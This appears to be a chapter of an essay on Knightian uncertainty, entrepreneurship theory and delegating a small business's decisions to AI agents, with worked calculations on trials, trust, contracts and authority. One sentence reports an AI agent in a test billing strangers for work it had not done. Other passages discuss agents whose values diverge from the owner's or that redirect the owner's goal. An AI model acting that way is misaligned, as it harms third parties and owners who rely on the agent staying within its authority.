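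The poster shop's agent could be in the same position. It might have noticed that no rival sells these prints and concluded that demand was weak. The museum's claim could also explain the lack of rivals, so strong demand becomes more likely relative to weak demand. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that the agent first added the claim without changing its probability ratios, and then learned something about demand. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because nothing prompted a second round of learning.

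The philosopher Anna Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) compares two cases that appear to have the same structure. In the first, you hear singing in the shower of a flat and think it equally likely to be the landlord or the tenant, Bob. Then you realize there may be another tenant, and it seems reasonable to lower the probability of both the landlord and Bob. In the second, you are about to see a coin toss and believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of heads should stay at one half, and only the probability of the lion should fall. But heads and the lion were equally likely before, so the ratio rule would require them to stay equally likely.

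Business forecasts raise the same problem. Suppose the agent gives the shop a 40 per cent chance of failing and sees weak demand as the only possible cause. It then learns that the payment company might freeze the account, and gives this a 10 per cent chance. If the 40 per cent came from a survey of demand, the freeze is an extra danger, and the chance of success falls from 60 to 54 per cent. If it came from records of how often similar shops fail, those records already include shops with frozen accounts. The chance of success then stays at 60 per cent, and the chance of failure from weak demand falls to 30 per cent. The agent must know where its original figure came from to choose between these answers.

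Roussos concludes from Mahtani's cases that people need a theory of how the list of possibilities changes before they can state a rule for spreading belief over it, and models such changes formally (*Awareness revision and belief extension*, 2024). An owner also has a practical reason to prefer forecasts based on records of whole outcomes, because such forecasts partly allow for causes nobody has listed.

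### Alertness to opportunities

Unlisted possibilities can also be profitable. Austrian school economists, who study markets as a process of learning under uncertainty, have long debated whether entrepreneurs find such possibilities or create them.

Israel Kirzner thought entrepreneurs find opportunities that other people's mistakes create. In the simplest case, a good sells at two prices because some buyers don't know about the cheaper seller. *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process* (Kirzner, 1997) distinguishes discovery from deliberate search because the entrepreneur notices an opportunity that nobody had suspected. An agent that knows it is missing a printer's prices can decide whether to look them up. Kirzner's entrepreneur removes "sheer ignorance", which would take no money or effort to remove but persists because nobody is aware of it.

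Critics complained that Kirzner's entrepreneur was too passive and faced no real uncertainty. In *Creativity and/or Alertness*, Kirzner (1999) replies that he had left out time and production to keep the analysis simple. When production takes time, entrepreneurs may have to help bring about the future they expect, which requires boldness and creativity. He still considers arbitrage the core of entrepreneurship. For example, an entrepreneur sees that the paper, ink and labour needed to make posters cost less today than the posters will sell for later.

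An AI agent would count as alert only if it noticed something it was not looking for. For example, it would be alert if the owner sent it to buy frames and it noticed that the supplier was clearing out old prints for $3 that collectors resell for $30. A program that compares print prices on fifty websites every night would only be searching, because its designer already suspected that the prices might differ.

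This distinction is hard to maintain if the owner pays the agent to read a thousand catalogues and report anything interesting. The reading has a cost and an expected return, like any other search, even though nobody has said what to look for. The owner's instructions can still affect what the agent finds, since an agent told to ignore everything except frames will not report the prints.

### Imagined futures

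The English economist G. L. S. Shackle gave imagination a much larger role. In *Decision* (1986), he describes choosing as imagining rival courses of events, attaching each to an action that might bring it about, and taking the action whose best result most outweighs its worst. The chooser has to invent the options and stops only when a deadline arrives. The list may therefore be incomplete, which is a problem for assigning probabilities because they must add up to one over a complete list.

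Shackle replaced probabilities with *potential surprise*, the degree of surprise a person would feel if something happened. These degrees do not have to add up to a fixed total. On learning about the museum, an agent could rate a claim as unsurprising without lowering its ratings for strong or weak demand. The ranks of disbelief in Go and Anderson's experiments work in much the same way. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, recommends the approach for risk analysis because analysts have only part of the knowledge that will turn out to matter. The approach removes the need to redistribute probability, but nobody can rate the surprise of an event they have not imagined.

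Shackle's admirer Ludwig Lachmann often said that the future is "unknowable though not unimaginable". A writer in the Mises Review calls this a dogma and asks what argument proves it. The complaint is fair if Lachmann meant the whole future, since a café owner knows roughly how many pastries will sell tomorrow. Econlib's *Ludwig Lachmann* describes his more modest claim that people interpret the same situation differently and so form different expectations. Garrison (1986), in *From Lachmann to Lucas*, explains that this matters to Austrian economists because treating expectations as no less subjective than tastes, as Shackle did, casts doubt on whether markets tend towards equilibrium. Kirzner's entrepreneurs move prices closer together by correcting mistakes, but there may be no correct price yet to find if the future depends on what people imagine and do.

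To decide in Shackle's sense, an AI agent must invent courses of action that nobody gave it, imagine how each might go well or badly, and commit to one by the deadline. An agent built on a language model can already do this. Shackle also wanted a decision to be a first cause, meaning that the past did not determine it. A program that gives the same answer whenever it starts from the same random numbers would fail this test. But nobody has shown that human merchants pass it, and an owner could not observe whether an agent does.

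Lachmann's point about interpretation is easier to apply. Ten copies of one model with the same information may well interpret a market the same way, though ten merchants would probably disagree about it. An owner who wants competing interpretations should use different models or give the copies different evidence.

### Starting from the means in hand

In 2001, after studying how experienced founders think, the management scholar Saras Sarasvathy described another way of starting a business, which she called *effectuation*. Founders who work this way start from who they are, what they know and whom they know, and ask what they could do with that, instead of choosing a goal and then looking for the best means of reaching it. They risk only what they can afford to lose. When other people commit money or effort, the founders let those commitments change the goal.

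Suppose the owner has a collection of old photographs, a friend with a café and $1,000 to spare. The friend agrees to hang twenty prints in return for a share of the sales. Several customers ask where the frames came from, and within a year the business mostly makes frames. The owner never needed to estimate the demand for posters. However, limiting the possible loss to an affordable amount only rules out ventures that are too expensive. It doesn't determine which of the cheap ones to try, and an owner could lose $1,000 on each of many ventures.

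An AI agent could do some of this. It would have to identify the available means, most of which belong to the owner, and get real commitments such as deposits or signed orders. The owner would have to set the affordable loss, since the owner bears it. Changing the goal is more awkward, because an agent that turned the poster shop into a framing business might be practicing effectuation well or disobeying the owner, depending on how much authority the owner had given it.

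### The dispute over AI and Knightian uncertainty

Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, argue that four connected problems each limit AI, and that its value to entrepreneurs depends on whether it can handle them. Roughly, the problems are that people do not know enough (actor ignorance), the future is not yet settled (practical indeterminism), other people do new things (agentic novelty) and rivals react to each other's moves (competitive recursion). If the shop's agent predicts that museum posters will sell, other agents may make the same prediction, and the market fills up.

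Townsend and colleagues trace the limits to *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if the only way to find out its outcome is to run it. Better forecasting would not remove this obstacle, which human founders also face. The argument therefore supports caution about anyone's predictions more than it supports keeping AI out of the founder's job.

Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) responded to the paper with a commentary titled *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*. Ramoglou developed his view further with Yanto Chandra and Qian Jin in *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?* (Journal of Management Studies), which argues that AI has made business ideas abundant, but that many of them are false positives, which look like opportunities but are not. In their example, an entrepreneur uses AI to find a gap in the market for a health supplement.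 The gap seems to fit consumer trends and competitors' positions, but the entrepreneur spends a year and their savings on the product before finding that the gap never existed.

A hypothetical example shows why false positives matter so much. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are real opportunities, and a screening process keeps 80 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the others. That leaves 16 real opportunities and 98 false positives, so about 14 per cent of the surviving ideas are real. Producing 2,000 ideas of the same quality would not change that share, but halving the false-positive rate would raise it to about 25 per cent.

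Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin want entrepreneurs to concentrate on eliminating ideas, using rules of thumb suited to their market. They give this task to people because they think humans have a more realistic sense than AI of what is possible. They admit that their model still needs testing. The division of labour between people and AI also needs testing, because it depends on how well current AI systems screen ideas, and that can change with each new release.

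In *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, Bhidé (2025) describes what happens after someone has chosen an idea. He limits uncertainty to doubt about information that people know they are missing, which excludes unknown unknowns. People fill the gaps with imagination, and because their experiences differ, they can honestly disagree. For example, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall linked stomach ulcers to a bacterium, sceptics thought the bacteria had merely infected people who already had ulcers. More data may not settle such disagreements, so founders have to win over investors, staff and customers with a plausible story. Even a spreadsheet of made-up figures can help, because it makes the future vivid and, if it is coherent, shows that the founder knows the industry and can cope with surprises.

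AI undermines that last use of the spreadsheet. If an agent can produce a detailed and coherent plan in a minute, the plan no longer shows that anybody understands the business. Morson and Ottino (2026) also worry that AI is better at arranging the past into a convincing story than at predicting what comes next. Such stories are selective even when true, and an owner may mistake their coherence for evidence. Investors could give more weight to things that are harder to generate, such as paid orders.

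### Novelty from models trained on the past

Some writers, including Van den Hauwe (2023) in *Why Machines Will Not Replace Entrepreneurs*, hold that AI cannot be entrepreneurial because it learns from the past and an entrepreneur has to create something new. Van den Hauwe argues that machines cannot deal with patterns absent from their training data, and that every attempt to make them form new hypotheses as humans do has failed. He also relies on the *no free lunch* theorem, according to which no search method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems.

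The theorem is correct but not enough to support the argument. A human founder's way of searching also does no better than any other across all possible problems, and real businesses face only a small, unusual selection of those problems. The claim about new hypotheses is out of date, because AI systems produced mathematical proofs containing new constructions in 2026.

Human inventions also draw on the past. Bhidé tells how the eye surgeon Charles Kelman was having his teeth cleaned with an ultrasound device when he thought of using ultrasound to break up cataracts. The device and the disease were familiar, but the combination was new. Learning from old material does not prevent a person or a machine from combining it in new ways.

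A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a system can discard any number of failed attempts and use up little besides computing time. A business idea has no such checker, so someone has to offer the product to customers, which takes money and weeks of waiting, and the market may change in the meantime. The proofs are therefore good evidence that AI can produce new ideas, but weak evidence that it can pick out the ones that will sell.

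### What a trial is worth

In the earlier comparison of holding the money, running a pilot and launching the shop, the pilot led to nothing further. An owner would normally look at the sales and then decide whether to launch. To be cautious, count the trial as costing $1,000 whatever happens and ignore anything it earns. If demand is strong, the owner launches and ends up $19,000 ahead in all. If it is weak, the owner stops, having lost $1,000. The expected value of trying first is

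19,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 20,000p − 1,000

The expected value of trying first is $1,000 at p = 0.1 and $11,000 at p = 0.6. Because the lowest expected value is now positive, even a maxmin owner acts. Trying first beats holding, the original pilot and an immediate launch at every value of p in the range. Maxmin, minimax regret over the priors, Bewley's rule and Levi's rule all recommend it, although they gave different recommendations before. Plain maximin, which ignores probabilities, still favours holding because the trial could lose $1,000.

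The owner knows no more about posters than before, but the right to stop, which economists call a *real option*, has removed the possible $10,000 loss. That right does not justify trying every idea. Trying first breaks even at p = 0.05, so if p could be as low as 0.04 on the evidence, its worst expected value would be −$200 and a maxmin owner would hold. Screening ideas makes a trial more valuable. If every idea had the poster shop's payoffs, trying one at random from the agent's 1,000 would lose $600 on average, since only 2 per cent are real opportunities, while trying one of the screened ideas would gain about $1,800.

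All this assumes that the trial reveals demand perfectly. Suppose instead that it gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether demand is strong or weak, and that the owner launches whenever it looks good. A mistaken launch loses $11,000 including the trial. At p = 0.1 the plan is worth

0.1(1 − e) × 20,000 − 0.9e × 10,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 − 11,000e

This amount is positive only if e is below about 9 per cent. If the trial is wrong one time in five, the amount is −$1,200, and the maxmin owner goes back to holding.

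The two kinds of error also have different costs. At p = 0.1, each extra percentage point of false encouragement costs $90 on average, while each point of false discouragement costs $20. An agent that tests the posters on the owner's friends, who buy out of kindness, therefore increases the more expensive error, false encouragement. At p = 0.6, the costs are $40 and $120, so the bigger danger is a trial strict enough to reject a good product.

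The owner may not know e either. Early customers may be unusually keen, and fifty sales are a small sample. But many shops have run trial advertisements and then launched the product, so the owner may be able to estimate from past records how often such trials are wrong, even if none cover museum posters. Trials also take time and can alert rivals. If a competitor copied the posters and cut the gain from launching to $12,000, a perfectly accurate trial would be worth only $200 at p = 0.1.

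The formula also omits anything not on the list. During the trial, customers might ask for calendars, or the museum might contact the shop about the posters before it has printed thousands of them. Such discoveries may be worth more than the information about demand, but nobody can include them in the calculation beforehand. Unlisted dangers can also make the trial's possible losses larger than they look. A $1,000 budget limits what the agent can spend, but the museum could still sue over the first fifty posters, and the owner would have to pay any damages.

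## Handing judgment to someone else

The owner of the poster shop can cap what the agent spends on a trial, but the agent still decides which posters to print and whom to sell them to. Frank Knight thought most people who control a business are in this position, because their main task is to choose who makes the decisions.

### Knight on the hired manager

In a large company, shareholders elect directors, directors choose executives, executives choose managers, and managers choose foremen. Knight concluded that control consists mainly of "selecting some one else to do the 'controlling'".

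He started at the bottom of the hierarchy, where even a machine tender meets situations that nobody foresaw, such as uneven material. The foreman cannot predict which movements the tender will have to make, but can predict fairly well that this tender will cope. The foreman therefore stops worrying about the material and takes responsibility for judging the tender correctly. The superintendent judges foremen in the same way, and may be good at it without being able to do a foreman's job. Even a company president who is free to make any decision does a routine job in this sense, since somebody else judged the president's abilities and bears the consequences.

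An old puzzle about profit is why shareholders take the gains and losses when a salaried manager seems to make all the decisions. Knight's solution was that "the crucial decision is the selection of men to make decisions", and the shareholders make that one. He mentions gambling houses that paid men a weekly salary to play poker with the customers. The players decided when to bluff, but the house chose them and covered their losses.

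By this reasoning, an owner who hands $10,000 to an AI agent has already made the crucial decision, even if they never look at a poster. The agent could not take over the responsibility. Knight thought that only someone with property or future earnings can really bear a loss for others, and the agent has neither.

### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's argument assumes that people can judge a decision-maker more accurately than they could judge the decision itself. He thought they did this partly by averaging over many decisions and partly by intuitively judging personality, which he compared to reading thoughts from small changes in a face. Employers used evidence of past performance when they had it, but he thought it usually helped them only a little.

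An owner's intuition is a poor guide to judging an AI agent. The agent has no face to read, and it can write confidently about a trade whether or not it would do well in it. Brunnermeier (2026), in a paper for the Jackson Hole economics symposium, warns that agents can study how people think and react, but that people may not be able to predict what the agents will do.

On the other hand, an owner can test an AI agent far more thoroughly than a job candidate. The agent can run 500 practice shops before starting work, each with different customers, suppliers and attempted frauds. The owner could then rely mostly on the evidence that Knight found so limited.

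The tests must cover many situations, because running many copies of the agent on the same ones adds little information. If an agent decides well in 80 of 100 different situations, the standard error of its success rate is 4 percentage points. If ten copies each face the same ten situations and always agree, there are 100 results but only ten independent ones, and the standard error at the same success rate is about 13 points. The situations also have to resemble the real job, and a simulated shop includes only the surprises its designer thought of.

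An employer who uses copies of one AI agent also loses a protection that Knight described. When an employer hires several people, their mistakes partly cancel out. If three managers are each independently right 80 per cent of the time, their majority decision is right about 90 per cent of the time. Three copies that always agree are still right only 80 per cent of the time. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise the same concern about the whole economy, where firms that use copies of one agent may all make the same mistake at once.

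Knight argued that once enough cases have shown how good someone's judgment is, employers compete for it and its value becomes a wage instead of a profit. If every poster shop can rent the same well-tested agent, its skill gives none of them an advantage. Any remaining profit goes to owners who were better at judging where to use the agent.

Knight assumed that a business has a single goal, making money, so everyone in it is only choosing how to pursue that goal. This assumption is riskier with AI than with people, because a human manager usually understands that the owner would not tolerate some ways of making money. The agent in Bottleneck Labs' test that billed strangers for work it had not done was pursuing the goal Knight described.

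### Original and derived judgment

Foss, Foss and Klein (2006), in *Original and Derived Judgment*, turned Knight's account into a theory of delegation. *Original judgment* is the owner's ultimate authority over resources. Owners can lend decision rights to employees, who then exercise *derived judgment* for as long as the owners consent. Foss, Foss and Klein call these employees "proxy-entrepreneurs". Foss and Klein (2012), in *Internal organization*, point out that employees often play a key part in developing new business opportunities.

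Employees with delegated authority can use knowledge the owners lack to find a profitable new market, but they can also use that authority to extract money from the firm. Owners have to weigh these possibilities against each other. Foss, Klein and Linder (2013), in *Organizations and Markets*, admit that the theory does not yet explain how owners judge other people's judgment, which Knight explained by appealing to intuition.

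The economist Peter Klein, who helped develop the theory, argues in the Mises Institute's *No Country for Old Probability Theorists* that AI agents can hold derived judgment but not original judgment. His legal reason is that only the owner can hire or fire an agent or widen its authority. His cognitive reason is that language models generate text from probabilities, so they operate under risk and not under Knightian uncertainty. The title refers to a story in which a killer tosses a coin to decide whether to shoot. One victim refuses to call the toss, because the killer chose to use the coin and is still making the decision.

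The legal reason is sound, but it also applies to people. A human manager who owns no part of the firm has only derived judgment, however capable they are. Legislators could also remove the obstacle. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving agents legal personhood, with assets in their own names that a court could seize. An agent that owned its shop would meet the legal condition without becoming any more capable.

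A reader raised a broader objection to the claim that owners exercise ultimate judgment, in the comments on *Short Piece on Probability Theory* (2009), a post on Organizations and Markets, a blog that Klein helped to write. Someone who buys into a mutual fund owns assets but leaves the choice of investments to others. The claim is true by definition if choosing the fund counts as ultimate judgment, and false if owners must judge the investments themselves. The objection is a good one, but a claim that is true by definition can still be useful, and this one identifies the person who can take away the agent's authority.

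The cognitive reason is much weaker. A language model assigns probabilities to text. It might give the word "launch" a probability of 0.7 after reading about the shop, but this does not mean the posters have a 70 per cent chance of selling. The agent faces the same market as a human founder, and the evidence may not support any single probability for either of them. The coin example in the Mises Institute article also counts against the argument, because it shows that a device with known odds can settle a question whose odds are unknown. Klein himself notes that people hotly dispute whether such models can deal with undefined possibilities.

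The cognitive reason would also rule out derived judgment. Klein describes an employee's derived judgment as decision-making under uncertainty, which language models could not do if they could handle only risk. Only the legal reason can support his conclusion that they have derived judgment but not the other kind.

*Theory Is All You Need* (2024) argues that AI prediction is largely backward-looking and imitative, whereas people reason forward from theories about causes. If true, this would be a good reason to delegate less, but an owner can test the claim. They could give the agent a simulated market in which an old pattern has just broken, such as a Christmas season with a postal strike, and see whether the agent works out the strike's effects or orders the usual stock.

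*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that any version of the claim precise enough to be falsifiable is already being falsified, and it connects judgment closely to searching for the best price. Kirzner would reply that people search when they already know what they are missing, so success at search proves little about judgment. That reply is fair only if its defenders can name something observable that judgment achieves and search does not, because otherwise "judgment" just means whatever machines have not done yet.

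Klein (2026), in *The Economics of AI*, argues that an AI can never decide whether to be an entrepreneur. Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* similarly holds that AI cannot originate the goals its calculations serve. Even if this is right, it makes little difference to the owner of the poster shop, who has already chosen the goal and wants to know how well the agent will pursue it.

### Trusting an agent with every decision

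*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives formal conditions for delegating, based on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach* (the options it can find or use).

Start with an agent that shares the owner's values. Let X be any quantity that depends on how things turn out, such as the profit from a new line. Write E(X) for the agent's expectation of X, and E_π for an expectation under the owner's own probabilities, π. The owner *totally trusts* the agent if

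E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

If an owner who totally trusts an agent learns only that it expects a profit of at least $500, the owner also expects at least $500. The same holds for any other quantity or amount. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that an owner is willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent if and only if the owner totally trusts it.

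Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with two states, which could be strong and weak demand. The owner thinks the two are equally likely. The agent has better information, and its beliefs depend on which state is true.

| True state | Agent's probability of strong demand | Agent's probability of weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weak demand | 0.1 | 0.9 |

One option pays 1 if demand is strong and −1 if it is weak, and the other pays the reverse. Each is worth 0 to the owner. If demand is going to be strong, the agent values the first option at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the second at −0.6, so it takes the first. If demand is going to be weak, it values them at −0.8 and 0.8 and takes the second. The agent chooses correctly in both states, so delegating is worth 1 to the owner.

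Total trust is a very strong condition because it covers every quantity. An agent might forecast poster sales very well but know less than the owner about the local printers. The owner would then not totally trust it, because they would do better making some decisions about printers themselves.

The condition is even harder to meet if the agent's values may differ from the owner's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, the owner can delegate everything only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead the owner to adopt the agent's preferences. If the owner would then prefer one act to another, the agent must prefer it too.

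### Delegating one kind of decision

Delegating a limited set of decisions takes much less agreement. In one of the paper's examples, the principal will face a bet on rain at an unknown price. The agent's probability of rain is always either 60 or 40 per cent, but the principal thinks the agent is far too underconfident. She is sure it will rain when the agent says 60 per cent and stay dry when it says 40. If the bet costs 90 cents and pays a dollar, the agent refuses it even at 60 per cent, when the principal would accept if she knew the agent's probability. Yet whatever the price, she does at least as well letting the agent decide as deciding without its information.

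Another example shows the tradeoff between better information and different values. A box is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8, and Alice can open it and take the contents or leave it shut. If she decides for herself, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob looks inside a different box first, which tells him one of the three amounts that Alice's box does not hold. If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants and decided for her, he would open the box unless only −5 and 3 remained possible, and she would get 2.33 on average.

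But Bob's own payoff is Alice's plus 4 or Alice's minus 3, with equal chances. If 4 is added, he opens the box whatever he has seen, and if 3 is subtracted, he opens it only if he has ruled out −5. Alice now gets an average of 1.92 by delegating, so she should decide for herself. Bob's information would have raised her average by 0.33, but the difference in their values lowers it by 0.42.

Access to more options can matter more than either. Herrmann and colleagues also imagine that Alice can choose from three boxes worth 0.67 on average, while Bob can choose from those and two better ones, with an average of 1.90. She should let him choose even if he charges her 1 each time. An AI agent that can negotiate with suppliers in thirty languages has a similar advantage over the shop's owner. It also has access to worse options, such as signing a hundred bad contracts in a night.

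If the same kind of decision comes up often, the owner doesn't need to know these figures in advance. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating the choice between deciding and delegating as a bandit problem, in which the owner tries both and learns which gives better results. They acknowledge that this works less well as the stakes rise. For example, an owner with $10,000 can afford to learn from a hundred small orders of frames, but not from a hundred launches.

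### When the principal has a set of priors

The principal in this framework is a Bayesian with a single prior, and the paper leaves other cases to future work. Some of its results change when the principal has a set of priors.

In this example, the agent is the one from the table, and the owner's probability of strong demand could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5. A venture gains 10 if demand is strong and loses 1 if it is weak. The agent always accepts it, because even when it puts the chance of strong demand at only 10 per cent, the expected value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. Delegating this decision is worth 4.5 to the owner if the prior is 0.5, but 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45 if the prior is 0.05, in which case the owner would do better to refuse.

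The owner therefore totally trusts the agent under some admissible priors but not others. The theorem still gives a safe test by requiring total trust under every prior in the set. For this agent, that means every prior must lie between 0.1 and 0.8. A maxmin owner whose range extends down to 0.05 would refuse this venture rather than let the agent decide.

A set of priors can also make advice harmful. Suppose the owner knows that strong and weak demand are equally likely. Launching the poster shop gains $20,000 if demand is strong and loses $10,000 if it is weak, so its expected value is $5,000. An untested agent studies the market and recommends launching or holding. Its recommendation is right with probability r, whether demand is strong or weak, and r could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

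If the agent recommends launching, the chance of strong demand becomes r. At the low end of the range, where r is 0.3, launching is worth 0.3 × $20,000 − 0.7 × $10,000 = −$1,000. If the agent recommends holding, the chance of strong demand becomes 1 − r, which could be as low as 0.1, and launching could be worth −$7,000. A maxmin owner who updates every prior therefore holds after either recommendation, even though launching was worth $5,000 before the agent studied anything. A Bayesian owner who put r at 0.6 would launch after either recommendation, so consulting the agent would lose them nothing.

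The maxmin owner could avoid the problem by committing to a plan before hearing the advice. One possible plan is to do whatever the agent recommends, which is worth

r/2 × 20,000 − (1 − r)/2 × 10,000 = 15,000r − 5,000

Following the agent's advice is at least as good as launching regardless only if the agent is right at least two thirds of the time. The owner should therefore test whether it is right that often before asking for advice.

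### Sharing the profit when some actions are unknown

An owner may not know everything an agent is able to do. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asks how a principal should pay an agent in that case. The principal sees only the output, knows some of the actions available to the agent, and has no probabilities for the others. She judges each contract by the worst it could bring her. The agent wants the highest expected pay after costs, and its pay can't be negative.

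Suppose the principal knows one action, which has an expected output of 100 and costs the agent 25. She offers half of whatever the agent produces. The known action would leave the agent with

½ × 100 − 25 = 25

The agent will choose something else only if it does at least as well. If the other action has expected output y and costs c, then

½y − c ≥ 25, so ½y ≥ 25 + c ≥ 25

The principal keeps the other half of the output, ½y, so she is guaranteed an expected share of at least 25, even if the agent does something she has never heard of. This is one of the few guarantees that still hold when she does not know all the agent's options, because it does not require her to list them.

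If the agent's share is a instead of one half, Carroll's formula gives a guarantee of

(1 − a)/a × (100a − 25) = 125 − 100a − 25/a

One half is the best share in this example. The guarantee falls to 22.5 if the agent gets 40 per cent and to about 23.3 if it gets 60 per cent. Carroll also proved that no other contract guarantees more than the best fixed share.

An example with a bonus shows why. Suppose the known action always produces exactly 100, and the principal pays 50 whenever output reaches 60. The known action earns the agent 25 after costs. But the agent might also have a free action that produces 60 half the time and nothing otherwise. That action also earns the agent 25 on average, and it leaves the principal with only 30 − 25 = 5. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) found that a principal can improve on the best fixed share by picking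 the share at random, provided she believes that randomizing protects her against the uncertainty.

The company that provides an AI agent can use half the profits of a poster shop, even though the agent itself has no obvious use for them. Suppose the known action is to run the provider's best model, with computing costs of 25. The provider may also have a model that costs nothing to run and produces an expected 60. With a half share, the provider would switch to that model because it would earn 30 after computing costs instead of 25, and the owner would also get 30. With a fixed fee of 50, the provider would make the most money by running a model that cost nothing and sold nothing, and the owner would lose the fee.

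The developer could also reward the model during training in proportion to simulated profits, but this is a weaker substitute for pay. Hadfield and Koh compare designing such rewards to writing contracts, which never cover everything, so nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimizing. Carroll's guarantee depends on the agent rejecting any action that pays it less than 25, so it does not hold for an agent pursuing something else.

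The guarantee also assumes that output cannot fall below zero. Suppose an unlisted action has an even chance of producing 100 or of bringing a lawsuit that costs 1,000. The provider would get half of the 100 but pay none of the damages, so it would expect to earn 25, the same as from the known action. The owner would expect to lose 475. A profit share therefore needs a cap on losses or a provider that shares them.

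### Formal and real authority

Having the owner approve each decision personally may do little to avoid these problems. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed why in 1997. They distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A boss who knows too little to assess a proposal will often approve it if the subordinate's interests seem close enough to the boss's own.

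Suppose an agent sends the owner 100 proposals a day and the owner has time to understand ten of them. If the owner approves the other 90 on trust, the agent has real authority over them, even though each one required the owner's approval. Reading the ten that would be hardest to undo protects the owner better than reading the first ten to arrive.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who investigates and overrules too often discourages subordinates from looking for good ideas. Giving up formal authority can therefore be worthwhile because it encourages their initiative. But bosses find it hard to keep a promise not to interfere. Foss and colleagues note that employees have little reason to believe a firm that promises never to interfere for a bad reason.

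This argument for giving up formal authority is weaker for AI agents. According to Hadfield and Koh, developers can in principle design agents that do not dislike work. Such an agent would search just as hard for its next idea after the owner had rejected the last twenty. The owner can therefore keep the right to overrule it without much reducing its initiative, but still has time to use that right on only a few proposals.

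### Preferences that appear only with the results

Each of these approaches assumes that the principal already knows what they want. Alice knows she prefers 8 to 3, and Carroll's principal wants as much output as possible. McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin (2026) argue that real principals often find out what they want by seeing what an agent has done.

The economist Friedrich Hayek held that no single mind can gather all the local and often unspoken knowledge on which an economy runs. In Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions*, Kiesling explains the three authors' argument that this problem remains with AI agents, but part of it moves into the relationship between the agent and its principal. The principal expresses some of the knowledge through the settings they choose, and the agent infers some of the rest. Some appears only when the principal sees a result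 and realises that it was not what they meant.

Their example is a household whose agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heating overnight. The family wakes up to a charged car and a lower bill, and wonders what the agent did. In the experimental energy market they built, owners program thermostats, batteries and water heaters with bids that reflect their preferences, and the devices adjust to the resulting price. But a family might bid low for heating and discover only on the first cold morning how much they dislike a 15-degree bedroom.

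This makes it harder to calculate the loss from misaligned values. Alice's loss of 0.42 from Bob's values could be calculated only because her own values were fixed. But the shop's owner might approve a plan to email past customers every day, and realise only after reading the replies that they would rather sell fewer posters than annoy people.

Knowledge Problem describes delegation as a loop in which the principal states preferences, sees outcomes, revises the preferences and delegates again. This favours starting with small decisions whose results arrive quickly. An owner can review one week of emails, see which messages they dislike, and change the instructions before the next week. Losing the whole $10,000 would also teach them how they feel about that loss, but it would leave no money for the agent to manage. The owner also needs to see all the results they care about. If the agent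 reports only sales, the owner may never find out that the emails annoyed customers.

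## How AI agents behave when the odds are unknown

Researchers have used two methods to study how AI agents behave when nobody can state the odds. Some ask language models to choose between gambles, as Ellsberg did with people. This isolates the models' attitude to unknown odds, but the models have nothing at stake. Other researchers give agents money and let them run businesses. These businesses lose real money, but how much they lose depends on many things besides the odds.

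### Language models and the unknown urn

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) first checked whether language models' choices fit the axioms behind expected utility, such as completeness. Models that write out their reasoning before answering fit the axioms better than models that answer immediately. The researchers then closely studied one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba.

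When the odds were known, Qwen3-4B came close to maximizing expected value. A typical question offered a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a 10 per cent chance of $100. Qwen3-4B switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more on average. It also took stated probabilities nearly at face value and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

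The researchers then offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a gamble with a known fifty-fifty chance and one with unknown odds, with the same prize for both. They worded the question neutrally and varied the prize. The model strongly preferred the known odds, a pattern called ambiguity aversion. Tak and colleagues describe "near-complete ambiguity aversion" as one of the main ways reasoning models still differ from people, only about half of whom avoid the unknown odds in such experiments.

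This is consistent with the model's good score on the axioms, which come from a theory of gambles with stated odds. Someone can satisfy all of those axioms and still break Savage's sure-thing principle when the odds are unknown.

However, the model's answer doesn't show whether its dislike of unknown odds is strong or very weak. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour also puts the chance of winning from the unknown mix at one half, and so is indifferent. An indifferent model that always breaks ties in favour of the option with a stated probability will choose the known odds every time. A better test would lower the known chance to 45 per cent and let the model pick its colour in the unknown urn. With a prize of $100, a model that still chose the known odds would give up $5 on average, by a Bayesian's estimate. Lowering the known chance further would show how much the model would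 give up to avoid the unknown mix.

The model's attitudes were also easy to change. When Tak and colleagues prompted it to simulate even mild fear, it never gambled, however good the gamble was. Prompting it to simulate sadness made it slightly more averse to the unknown mix, although sadness tends to make people less averse. When the researchers instead induced sadness by altering the model's internal activations, its aversion fell, and it fell most for large prizes. An owner who writes "we can't afford to lose this money" in an agent's instructions may therefore change its choices much more than they intended.

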